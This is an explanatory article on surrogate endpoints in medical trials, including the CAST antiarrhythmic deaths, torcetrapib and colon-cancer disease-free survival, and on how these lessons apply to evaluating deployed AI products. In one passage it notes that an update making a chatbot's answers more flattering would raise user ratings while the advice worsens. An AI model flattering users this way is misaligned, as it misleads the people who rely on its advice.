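# Surrogate endpoints and delayed harms in evaluating deployed AI systems

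## What a surrogate endpoint is, and the heart-drug trial in which one misled doctors

A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate for short, is a quick or cheap measure that researchers use in place of the result they care about, called the true outcome. The term comes from medicine. The true outcome of a heart drug might be survival over ten years, but few companies or patients can wait that long, so a trial measures cholesterol instead. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly judge a change to a chatbot or a tutoring program by what users do over the next few days, though it may take months to learn whether those users are less lonely or more capable.

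Bone density is an easy example of a surrogate endpoint. Doctors prescribe osteoporosis drugs to prevent fractures, but a trial may need many years to count enough of them, so researchers often measure bone density with scans instead. The statistician Andrew Gelman reprints a warning about headlines such as "New drug improves bone density by 40%", because a reader cannot tell from the density whether anyone broke fewer bones. Sometimes patients break more bones even though their density rises. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, the biostatistician David DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 postmenopausal women. Fluoride raised the density of the spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among the women who did not.

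Those figures come from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets a placebo (a dummy pill) or the usual care. This makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If they later differ by more than luck would produce, the treatment caused the difference. The average difference is called the treatment effect. A treatment has a separate effect on each outcome that researchers measure, and it can improve one while worsening another. Fluoride greatly increased spinal density but tripled fractures outside the spine.

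An A/B test is a randomised trial of software. A company gives a changed version of its product to a random share of users and the old version to the rest, usually for days or weeks. It then compares the two groups on its deployment metrics, the measures it collects from a system in use, most of which are surrogates.

| Deployment metric | True outcome it stands for | When the true outcome appears |
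|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer | Whether the advice served the person who followed it | Weeks to years |
| Users who come back the next day | Lasting wellbeing | Months |
| Practice problems solved with an AI tutor | What the student can do without the tutor | End of term or later |
| Coding tasks finished per week | Code that others can maintain, and the programmer's own skill | Months to years |
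| Cancers detected at screening | Fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths | Years |
| Clicks on advertisements | Whether people go on using and trusting the service | Months to years |

A larger A/B test doesn't show whether a surrogate predicts the outcome it stands in for. With ten million users, a company can measure the effect on return visits to a fraction of a percent and still not know the effect on wellbeing. Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer and, because they count deaths, have better records of what happens when a surrogate is wrong. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in the United States in 1987.

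### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

In the 1980s, 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably from a fatal heart rhythm. Many survivors also had extra heartbeats that started too early, in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients often don't feel these beats, and doctors find them with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder that the patient wears for about a day.

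Patients with more of these extra beats died more often. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist James Maloney (1989) recalls that this link held regardless of how strongly the heart pumped, so the beats seemed to predict death independently. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* cites an earlier study in which patients who had short runs of rapid beats more than a week after a heart attack had twice the risk of sudden death. Drugs that suppressed extra beats already existed, and it seemed to follow that they would save lives.

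Many doctors acted on that reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors prescribed them much more widely. According to Maloney, the manufacturers estimated in April 1989 that more than 200,000 Americans were taking either drug. Maloney adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the known risk that the drugs could themselves cause rhythm disturbances.

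Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths. Earlier trials of rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small and might have used the wrong doses or the wrong patients. Beta blockers did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they also affect the heart in many ways besides its rhythm. So the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the US government body for heart research, first ran a pilot study in 500 patients to find drugs that suppressed the beats well, and then paid for a trial large enough to measure the drugs' effect on deaths.

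### What CAST did and found

CAST enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had few or no symptoms from them. Their hearts also had to be weakened, pumping out no more than 55% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat, or no more than 40% if the heart attack was more than 90 days earlier.

In an unusual preliminary stage before randomisation, every patient openly took one of the study drugs, and doctors adjusted the treatment to suppress their extra heartbeats. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients entered the main trial only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the preliminary stage and 1,727 (75%) had passed it, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The trial then randomly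 assigned those who passed to the active drug or a matching placebo. Of these, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo, and 272 were in the comparison of moricizine with placebo.

This stage made CAST a clean test of a surrogate. The drugs had already suppressed extra beats in every patient before the comparison began, so if suppression saved lives, it should have saved lives in this group. Nobody could attribute the results to the drugs failing to suppress the beats.

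After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The *Preliminary report* gives the risk of death on the drugs as 2.5 times the risk on placebo. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.6 to 4.5. The events that the drugs were supposed to prevent, deaths from a disturbed heart rhythm and cardiac arrests that the patient survived, were 3.6 times as likely on the drugs, with 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

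A fuller count, which takes in 1,498 patients over the same average of ten months, shows how the deaths divided.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide comparison | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide comparison | 323 | 318 |
| Deaths from a disturbed rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
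| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Flecainide looked harmful when its results were considered separately. According to the label warning reproduced by DrugCentral, there were 16 deaths or cardiac arrests among 315 patients on flecainide and 7 among 309 on its placebo. With so few events, the ratio between the two rates is imprecise.

An independent safety board reviewed the interim figures in April 1989 and found the excess of deaths, Maloney writes, "to its surprise". The rules for ending the trial early reflected an expectation that the drugs would help. DeMets lists a statistical boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm. NHLBI stopped the encainide and flecainide arms that month and announced the result through the press, because it judged that reaching doctors first would take months and that patients might die as a result. The FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to stop using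 the two drugs for any rhythm disturbance that was not immediately life-threatening.

Moricizine stayed in the trial because patients taking it had not died at a significantly higher rate. Maloney cautioned at the time that more patients and longer follow-up might change that result. The investigators called the continuation *CAST-II*. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to suffer serious rhythm disturbances. This gave the drug a better chance of showing a benefit, because these patients had the most to gain. The investigators stopped this trial early as well, in August 1991, after excess deaths among patients taking moricizine.

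### What probably killed the patients

The investigators could not explain the deaths. Fainting, new heart attacks, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo. Only deaths and cardiac arrests differed, which made the deaths harder to explain. A doctor watching for side effects would have seen nothing wrong, and a Holter recording would have shown far fewer abnormal heartbeats. The increase in deaths was also too small for one doctor to notice. At the rates in the *Preliminary report*, a cardiologist with twenty such patients would expect 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them.

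The most likely explanation is that patients tolerated the drugs until their hearts next ran short of blood (ischaemia), and the drugs then made a survivable episode fatal. Events with an ischaemic pattern were equally frequent in the two groups, at 21% over a year, but 55 patients on the drugs died in them, compared with 17 on placebo. Experiments on dogs also support this explanation. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, reports that in dogs with acute ischaemia the drug set off dangerous rhythms at concentrations within the range that doctors aim for in patients. In dogs whose heart attack had healed, it took roughly twenty times as much. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the CAST deaths to remaining ischaemia and to scar in the heart muscle, and notes that fewer than two in five of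 the patients had had a procedure to restore blood flow. The explanation is unproven, but it fits both the timing of the deaths and the even split of non-fatal events between the groups.

### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Doctors were right to see extra beats as a warning sign, because patients who have more of them die more often. Their mistake, which CAST exposed, was to infer that a drug that removes the beats also removes the danger. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, summarizes the point as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". It adds the stricter condition that the treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture its whole net effect on the true outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice had already set out this condition formally in 1989.

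Thomas Fleming and DeMets had sorted the ways a surrogate can fail that condition into four cases in a 1996 article, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* DeMets reproduces their scheme.

The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing the outcome. For example, scarred heart muscle might cause both extra heartbeats and sudden deaths, in which case a drug that suppresses the beats would not treat the scar. Beta blockers lend this some support, since they prolong life after a heart attack in a way that, according to Maloney, seems to have little to do with suppressing extra beats. If extra beats are only a by-product, that would explain why the CAST drugs did no good, but not why they killed people.

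A surrogate can also mislead when the disease does its damage along several paths and the treatment acts only on the one that the surrogate measures. Doctors treating HIV used to track the count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. In a trial that compared two early HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, in 467 patients, didanosine was ahead by about 20 cells after two months, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the higher count brought patients no visible benefit. DeMets gives 157 cases of AIDS or death on didanosine and 152 on zalcitabine, and there were somewhat more deaths on didanosine, 100 against 88.

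A surrogate can also make a useful treatment look ineffective, because the treatment may work in a way the surrogate does not measure. Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that free the patient's immune system to attack a tumour. Researchers often judge them by how many tumours shrink, but some of the benefit comes later and without much early shrinkage. DeMets and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 trials in which the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. A company that dropped every checkpoint inhibitor with a poor shrinkage rate would abandon some drugs that prolong life.

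Surrogates are most dangerous when a treatment has effects that bypass them, and often bypass the disease too. The CAST drugs probably belong here, and so does torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) tested whether torcetrapib prevented heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events by giving 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), Pfizer halted the trial in December 2006, when 82 patients had died on the combination and 51 on atorvastatin alone. A month earlier, the trial's safety board had told the company it saw no reason to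 stop.

How torcetrapib harmed those patients is still not quite clear. It raised blood pressure, but the investigators found that patients with larger rises died less often. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) describes the cause as unknown and lists two other possible explanations, a rise in aldosterone (a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt) and some harm from the HDL mechanism itself. *Beyond Body Weight* (2026), a review of drug development, more definitely attributes the harm to aldosterone, blood pressure and disturbed salt levels, all separate from the drug's effect on cholesterol. The blood-pressure finding is a reason to be less certain. Still, deaths from causes outside the heart and blood vessels also rose, and an effect unrelated to HDL explains those more easily. The extra HDL may also have done no good, since studies run alongside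 the main trial found that torcetrapib did not reduce the fatty deposits in the coronary arteries.

### Surrogates that held up

HIV also provides one of medicine's best surrogates: viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. Regulators approve HIV drugs based on their ability to lower it, and drug combinations that keep it very low also keep patients alive and free of AIDS. Viral load is a better surrogate than the CD4 count because the virus is what destroys the immune system, and HIV drugs help patients almost entirely by stopping the virus from multiplying. Viral load therefore reflects nearly all of a drug's benefit. But a drug could clear the virus from the blood and still damage the liver, so trials of HIV drugs record side effects separately.

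DeMets and colleagues likewise count blood pressure as a validated surrogate in trials of drugs for high blood pressure, because many completed trials measured both the pressure and what happened to the patients. They limit the validation to the kinds of drug in those trials, since a new class, or even a new drug in an old class, may have an unintended effect that the earlier drugs lacked.

Bad trial results, like good ones, should be applied cautiously to conditions the trial did not study. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts that CAST justified a warning for patients with weak hearts and a past heart attack, but objects that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in many heart conditions the trial had not studied. This caution is hard to apply to AI systems because the product keeps changing. A rating that tracked the quality of a chatbot's answers last year, when updates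 mostly corrected errors of fact, may stop tracking it once updates mostly change the tone.

### Wrong from the start, or right until later

Fleming and DeMets classified failures by cause. Anyone designing a test also needs to know about timing, because two different faults can each produce a good metric and a bad outcome.

In CAST, the surrogate was misleading from the start. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats on the Holter recordings while raising the risk of death over the same months. Another year of recordings would still have shown improvement. The only remedy for this fault is to measure something else, as NHLBI did by counting deaths. Chatbot ratings have the same fault if an update makes the answers more flattering, because the ratings rise at the same time as the advice gets worse.

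Other metrics correctly show that a treatment helps at first, but the evaluation ends before a delayed harm appears. The painkiller rofecoxib, for instance, looked safe in short studies and caused heart attacks in longer ones. An AI tutor could likewise help a student finish tonight's homework correctly and understand the problem, but leave the student less able to work alone by the end of the year. In such cases the metric may not need replacing, but the evaluation has to run longer or include a later follow-up.

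Early results can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. In a trial that followed 1,441 people with diabetes for an average of six years, tight control of blood sugar at first seemed to harm the eyes, judging by tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels. With longer follow-up, DeMets reports, the same treatment clearly reduced loss of sight and the need for laser surgery.

Rare harms are easy to mistake for delayed ones. Torcetrapib's safety board saw no reason to stop the trial in November 2006 but a clear reason in December. The drug may not have become more dangerous between those dates; deaths may have accumulated until the difference was too large to attribute to chance. A company with millions of users can detect a rare harm in a two-week A/B test if it records that harm, but adding users won't help it detect a harm that takes six months to develop.

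## How a surrogate is validated: disease-free survival in colon cancer

Many people with colon cancer have adjuvant chemotherapy, which is given after surgery to kill cancer cells that the surgeon could not see. It is meant to keep patients alive, so researchers traditionally judged it by overall survival, counting deaths for five years. They can get an answer sooner by measuring disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies of any cause, because about 80% of relapses happen in the first three years.

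Disease-free survival is a plausible surrogate because most patients who relapse die of their cancer. But suppressing extra heartbeats also seemed a plausible surrogate until CAST found that drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed stricter tests for surrogates. Colon cancer is a good example of their use because researchers could draw on the records of more than 20,000 patients.

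### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed calling a measure a "surrogate" only if a test for no effect on it is also a valid test for no effect on the true outcome.

The condition that secures this is short. Write Z for the treatment a patient gets, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, such as death within five years. P(T | S, Z) is the probability of that outcome among patients with a given surrogate value and a given treatment. Prentice's central condition, in the simplified form that Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) use in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, is:

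P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Two patients with the same surrogate value must run the same risk, whichever treatment they had. To see why this is enough, split the overall risk on a treatment by surrogate value:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

The sum runs over every value s that the surrogate can take. If Prentice's condition holds, Z drops out of the first factor, and the treatment can change the risk only by moving patients from one surrogate value to another. A treatment with no effect on the surrogate therefore has no effect on the outcome. To infer an effect on the outcome from an effect on the surrogate, we must also assume that the surrogate predicts the outcome and that the changes in risk from moving patients between surrogate values don't cancel out.

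Prentice applied the condition to cancer relapse after surgery, where it is hard to meet. Among patients who have not relapsed, the death rate must be the same with and without chemotherapy, so the drugs must not cause deaths in some other way. Disease-free survival partly addresses this problem because it counts deaths as well as relapses. Among patients who have relapsed, the death rate must also be the same with and without chemotherapy, which might not hold if the drugs change where in the body the cancer returns.

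A measure can satisfy the condition for one kind of treatment but not another. Prentice gives the example of smoking. Researchers comparing two education programmes to prevent lung cancer could reasonably measure how much people smoke afterwards. That measure would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to protect smokers' lungs, since the pill could work without anyone smoking less.

### Checking the condition in one trial

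Freedman and colleagues tested the condition on data from a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease. If cholesterol is a perfect surrogate, men with the same cholesterol level should have had the same risk whether they took the drug or the placebo.

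| Cholesterol after one year (mg/dl) | Heart attacks and heart deaths, placebo | Heart attacks and heart deaths, cholestyramine |
|---|---|---|
| Under 180 | 0 of 7 | 9 of 106 (8.5%) |
| 180–230 | 8 of 91 (8.8%) | 34 of 675 (5.0%) |
| 230–280 | 78 of 1,069 (7.3%) | 54 of 742 (7.3%) |
| 280–330 | 64 of 636 (10.1%) | 23 of 304 (7.6%) |
| Over 330 | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |

In the largest group, the rates match almost exactly. In the groups on either side, the men on the drug did better, which might mean the drug helps in some way besides lowering cholesterol, or might be luck. A statistical test found no significant remaining effect. This is weak support for Prentice's condition, which requires that there be no remaining effect, because a trial can easily miss an effect that exists.

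So Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the benefit the surrogate accounts for. They estimate the treatment effect twice, once as it stands and once after adjusting for the surrogate:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

Adjusting for a perfect surrogate leaves a treatment effect of zero, so the surrogate explains 100% of the effect. In the cholestyramine trial, the unadjusted effect was −0.261 on the log-odds scale, meaning that the drug lowered the odds of a heart attack or heart death by about 23%. After adjustment for cholesterol, the effect was −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. The 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, which Freedman and colleagues call too wide to be useful.

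The proportion of a treatment's effect explained by a surrogate can correctly exceed 100%. Suppose a drug prevents three deaths by improving the surrogate and causes one death through a side effect. The net benefit is two deaths prevented, so the proportion explained is three divided by two, or 150%. Because the measure is a ratio of the effect through the surrogate to the total effect, it becomes very unstable when the total effect is small or uncertain.

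Showing how much of a treatment's effect a surrogate explains also requires a bigger effect than most trials find. The benefit of cholestyramine was about twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance. That is just enough for statistical significance. Freedman and colleagues calculated that even if a surrogate explained the whole effect, a trial with an effect twice its standard error would have at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half. With an effect four times its standard error, the chance rises to 92%. Showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters is harder, with a 73% chance even when the effect is eight times its standard error.

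### Comparing the same people

A bigger trial would narrow the interval but would not remove confounding, where the people being compared differ in some way that nobody measured. Patients are randomly assigned to chemotherapy, but relapse is not random. Suppose chemotherapy prevents the relapses that are easiest to prevent. Patients who relapse despite it will then have more aggressive cancers, on average, than those who relapse without it, and they will die sooner even if the drug did them no harm. Comparing relapsed patients in the two groups would wrongly suggest that chemotherapy affects death in some way other than by preventing relapse. Confounding can also hide such an effect when it is real.

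In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification as a way around this. Weir and Taylor (2022) describe it in *Informed decision-making*, a review of validation methods. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, S(0) without the new treatment and S(1) with it, but doctors see only one. Patients with the same pair of values form a stratum. Neither value depends on which treatment the patient actually got, so comparing treatments within a stratum is fair.

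In colon cancer, some patients would relapse with or without chemotherapy, and some would not relapse either way. Others would relapse only without it, and perhaps a few only with it. Frangakis and Rubin require that the treatment have no effect on the true outcome in people whose surrogate it does not change. For colon cancer, this means chemotherapy must not affect survival in either of the first two groups.

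This definition is cleaner than Prentice's but harder to check. A patient who is well three years after chemotherapy may have been helped by the drug, or may have stayed well without it. No record can show which, so researchers have to make assumptions about how the strata behave that the data cannot fully test. Frangakis and Rubin also set a more practical requirement, that the surrogate predict the true outcome well in a future study that measures only the surrogate.

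### How everyone can benefit from the surrogate and still lose

A treatment's effect on a surrogate can be the opposite of its effect on the true outcome, even when the surrogate has a sound causal link to that outcome. In this surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

Suppose a company redesigns a language-learning app. The company uses the number of lessons a user finishes each week as a surrogate for the true outcome, the user's score on a language test a year later. Four fifths of the users are casual learners, who finish one more lesson a week after the redesign. Each weekly lesson raises their score by only 0.1 points, because they pay little attention. The remaining fifth study seriously and gain a full point from each weekly lesson, but the redesign irritates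 them and they finish two fewer a week.

| | Casual learners (80%) | Serious learners (20%) | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weekly lessons | +1 | −2 | +0.4 |
| Test points per weekly lesson | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Change in test score | +0.1 | −2 | −0.32 |

An A/B test would show a clear improvement of 0.4 lessons a week (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). Test scores would fall by 0.32 points (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 2). If the company multiplied the average gain in lessons by the average value of a lesson, it would predict that scores rise by 0.11. The prediction fails because the redesign takes lessons away from the people who learn most from them. Write ΔS for a user's change in lessons and b for what a lesson is worth to that user:

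average of (ΔS × b) = average of ΔS × average of b + covariance of ΔS and b

With the numbers above, −0.32 = 0.11 − 0.43. The covariance is negative when the largest gains in the surrogate go to people for whom it matters least. With the other numbers unchanged, lessons still rise and scores still fall for any share of serious learners between about 5% and 33% of users.

Lessons help every user in this example, and the redesign affects scores only through lessons. The example therefore meets Frangakis and Rubin's causal requirement, yet the redesign still does harm. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe two other ways the paradox can arise. A treatment may do direct harm that outweighs its benefit through the surrogate, as probably happened in CAST. Confounding may also make the surrogate look more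 useful than it is. For example, motivated people finish more lessons and also score higher, so the effect of motivation is wrongly attributed to the lessons.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele turned the three routes into questions to ask before trusting a surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly? Might confounding explain the link between surrogate and outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another? *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* notes that answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence, though the judgement remains subjective. According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, VanderWeele considered evidence from many trials the best protection against these problems.

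### Moving from one trial to many

Prentice's condition and the proportion explained concern unit-level surrogacy, which is whether the surrogate accounts for the treatment's effect on the true outcome of the same people within one trial. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues turned to trial-level surrogacy, which is whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true outcome. Researchers can check this directly if they have many trials that measured both.

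For patient j in trial i, and leaving aside refinements, the model is a pair of equations:

S_ij = baseline for S in trial i + α_i × Z_ij + error

T_ij = baseline for T in trial i + β_i × Z_ij + error

Z_ij is 1 for patients on the new treatment and 0 for the others, so α_i is the treatment effect on the surrogate in trial i and β_i is the effect on the true outcome. The two error terms belong to the same patient. The square of their correlation is the unit-level R², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely surrogate and outcome go together in individuals once the model has taken out the effects of treatment and trial. The trial-level R² uses the effects instead:

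trial-level R² = 1 − (variance of β_i that α_i does not predict ÷ total variance of β_i)

A value of 1 means that a treatment's effect on the outcome can be predicted exactly from its effect on the surrogate, and a value of 0 means that the surrogate effect is no help. Only this second R² bears directly on whether to adopt a new treatment. Before CAST, the link between extra heartbeats and deaths was known only at the unit level.

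The method can also be tested on trials whose true outcomes are already known. In *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) hide one trial's true outcome, predict it from that trial's surrogate and all the other trials, and check whether the real result falls inside the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial.

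To find a pattern, researchers need many trials of treatments that differ in how well they work. Even then, a high R² does not rule out the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that when treatment effects are small, even a strong correlation leaves some chance that a treatment slightly improves the surrogate but slightly harms the outcome.

### Eighteen trials of colon cancer

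In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues published the test of disease-free survival. They pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomised trials of adjuvant chemotherapy, which gave 25 comparisons between a new treatment and a control. For each comparison they calculated one hazard ratio for disease-free survival, with patients followed for a median of three years, and another for overall survival at five years. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means that patients on the new treatment have the event at 80% of the rate in the control group.

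The correlation between the two sets of hazard ratios was 0.92, which gives a trial-level R² of about 0.85. In 23 of the 25 comparisons, a significance test on disease-free survival led to the same conclusion as one on overall survival. An advisory committee had already voted unanimously to endorse disease-free survival for adjuvant colon cancer trials, as The Pink Sheet reported in *Colon Cancer Adjuvant Therapies Should Show 3-Year Disease-Free Survival, Cmte. Says* (2004).

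Disease-free survival worked well as a surrogate largely because death tended to follow soon after relapse. Half of the patients who relapsed died within a year of it, and 91% of those who relapsed within three years had died by year five. Deaths without a relapse count towards both disease-free and overall survival, which adds to the agreement. Sargent and colleagues limited their conclusion to treatments based on fluorouracil, the standard drug, and warned that a barely significant gain in disease-free survival might not bring a significant gain in overall survival.

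An R² does not show how large a gain in disease-free survival must be to predict a gain in overall survival. In *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) repeat two objections to relying on R². First, no surrogate in practice reaches 1, and nobody knows what lower value should suffice. Second, unless R² is 1, some uncertainty about the true outcome remains however many patients join the new trial, whereas a trial that counts deaths can reduce its uncertainty as far as its budget allows.

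The surrogate threshold effect is a more practical figure. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true outcome with a stated confidence, usually 95%. Researchers fit a line through the earlier trials, draw a band around it that should contain the result of a new trial, and find the point where the whole band lies on the side of benefit. On the scale of logarithms of hazard ratios, where benefits are negative, that point is the value of α that solves:

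predicted β + 1.96 × standard error of the prediction = 0

Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008) did this in *Exploring and Validating Surrogate Endpoints in Colorectal Cancer*, using the same 18 trials. They also asked how early researchers could stop counting relapses in a trial.

| Period over which disease-free survival counts | Correlation with effect on overall survival | Surrogate threshold effect (hazard ratio) |
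|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 3 years | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| All available follow-up | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The first three rows predict overall survival at five years, and the last row uses all the follow-up for both measures. After one year, a treatment would have to reduce relapses and deaths by 39% to support a confident prediction of longer survival. After three years, a 19% reduction is enough. These figures assume a new trial so large that its own estimate is exact, so an ordinary trial would need to show a larger reduction.

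The fitted line for three years is:

log(hazard ratio for overall survival) = 0.03 + 0.90 × log(hazard ratio for disease-free survival)

A treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for disease-free survival therefore has a predicted ratio of 0.84 for overall survival, a 16% lower death rate. When disease-free survival was measured at one year, the slope was only 0.50, meaning that a given difference in disease-free survival predicted half as large a difference in overall survival. Early results overstated the eventual survival gain because chemotherapy prevented relapses mostly in the first two years. Someone who looked only at the correlation, which was 0.86, could have missed this.

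Burzykowski and colleagues then tested the line on three Japanese trials that they had not used to fit it. These trials compared oral drugs related to fluorouracil with no further treatment in 5,233 patients with colon or rectal cancer. The results of all eight comparisons fell within the predicted limits, but the test was not very demanding because the limits were wide. In one group of rectal cancer patients, the predicted hazard ratio for death was 0.73 and the actual one was 0.91, which was still within the limits of about 0.50 to 1.08. The drugs were also closely related to those in the original trials, so we can infer little from the result about what a new kind of drug would do.

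### When treatment after relapse improved

The link between relapse and death at five years depended on how quickly patients died after relapse, and that time grew longer. *Survival following recurrence in stage II and III colon cancer*, which used the same collection of trials, found a median of 13.3 months from relapse to death, but longer survival in patients who had joined trials more recently. Newer drugs later extended the median to about two years.

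*Association between disease-free survival and overall survival when survival is prolonged* (2010) estimated the effect of longer survival after relapse by altering the original records. When the researchers doubled every patient's time from relapse to death, the trial-level R² between disease-free survival at three years and overall survival at five fell to 0.51. With six years of survival data it was 0.67, and with seven it was 0.70. The association at five years was weaker partly because five years had become too early to measure overall survival. More of the relapsed patients were still alive at that point, so a count of deaths missed many that would come later.

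Disease-free survival tracked overall survival more closely in real trials than in the simulation. *Reevaluating disease-free survival as an endpoint vs overall survival* (Yin, Salem and colleagues, 2022) analyzed nine trials from 1998 to 2009 with 18,396 patients, many of whom received newer drugs. The trial-level R² for overall survival at five years was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98), and it rose with longer follow-up. A second statistical model gave 0.92 (0.83 to 1.00). Results were similar in the three trials of biologics, a newer class of drug.

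Whether 0.82 is high enough depends on the standard used. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the health system, counts a link as strong only if the lower end of the confidence interval is at least 0.72, and as weak if the upper end is at most 0.49. By that rule, the link for disease-free survival is strong in one of Yin and colleagues' two models and falls in the uncertain range between strong and weak in the other. Since the choice of model can change the rating of even one of the best-studied surrogates in cancer, a fixed threshold shouldn't be the only test of whether a surrogate is good enough.

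Even within colorectal cancer, the validation does not apply to every group of patients. *Current and Future Perspectives of Adjuvant Therapy for Resected Colorectal Liver Metastases* concludes that relapse-free survival is not a validated surrogate for overall survival after surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the liver. One analysis of trials found only a weak correlation between the two. A possible reason is that surgeons can often operate again, which makes an early relapse less likely to be fatal.

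### Most cancer surrogates do worse

Disease-free survival after adjuvant treatment has also been found to be a valid surrogate in some other cancers. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports on eight trials in 21,480 patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, a type that grows in response to a particular protein. The trial-level R² was 0.85, but only after the researchers excluded one trial that did not fit. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* found disease-free survival valid for adjuvant chemotherapy in the most common form of lung cancer.

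Other surrogates have done worse than these. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. Tumour shrinkage has a particularly poor record. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) collected 63 studies covering 20 types of cancer and found that the link between shrinkage and overall survival varied widely, with no clear pattern by cancer type. Prentice gave two reasons in 1989 why tumour shrinkage might be a poor surrogate. A drug may shrink tumours but also have life-threatening side effects, and a measure that counts only tumours that vanish misses the effect of drugs that partly shrink many tumours.

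Some surrogates have not been checked against survival. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* examined 73 approved uses of cancer drugs with no documented survival benefit. For 35 of them, it found no published study of whether the surrogate tracked survival. Among the other 38, the correlation was high for 10, moderate for 7 and low for 21. This sample leans towards bad surrogates because it excludes drugs already shown to prolong life, but the missing studies are a problem regardless.

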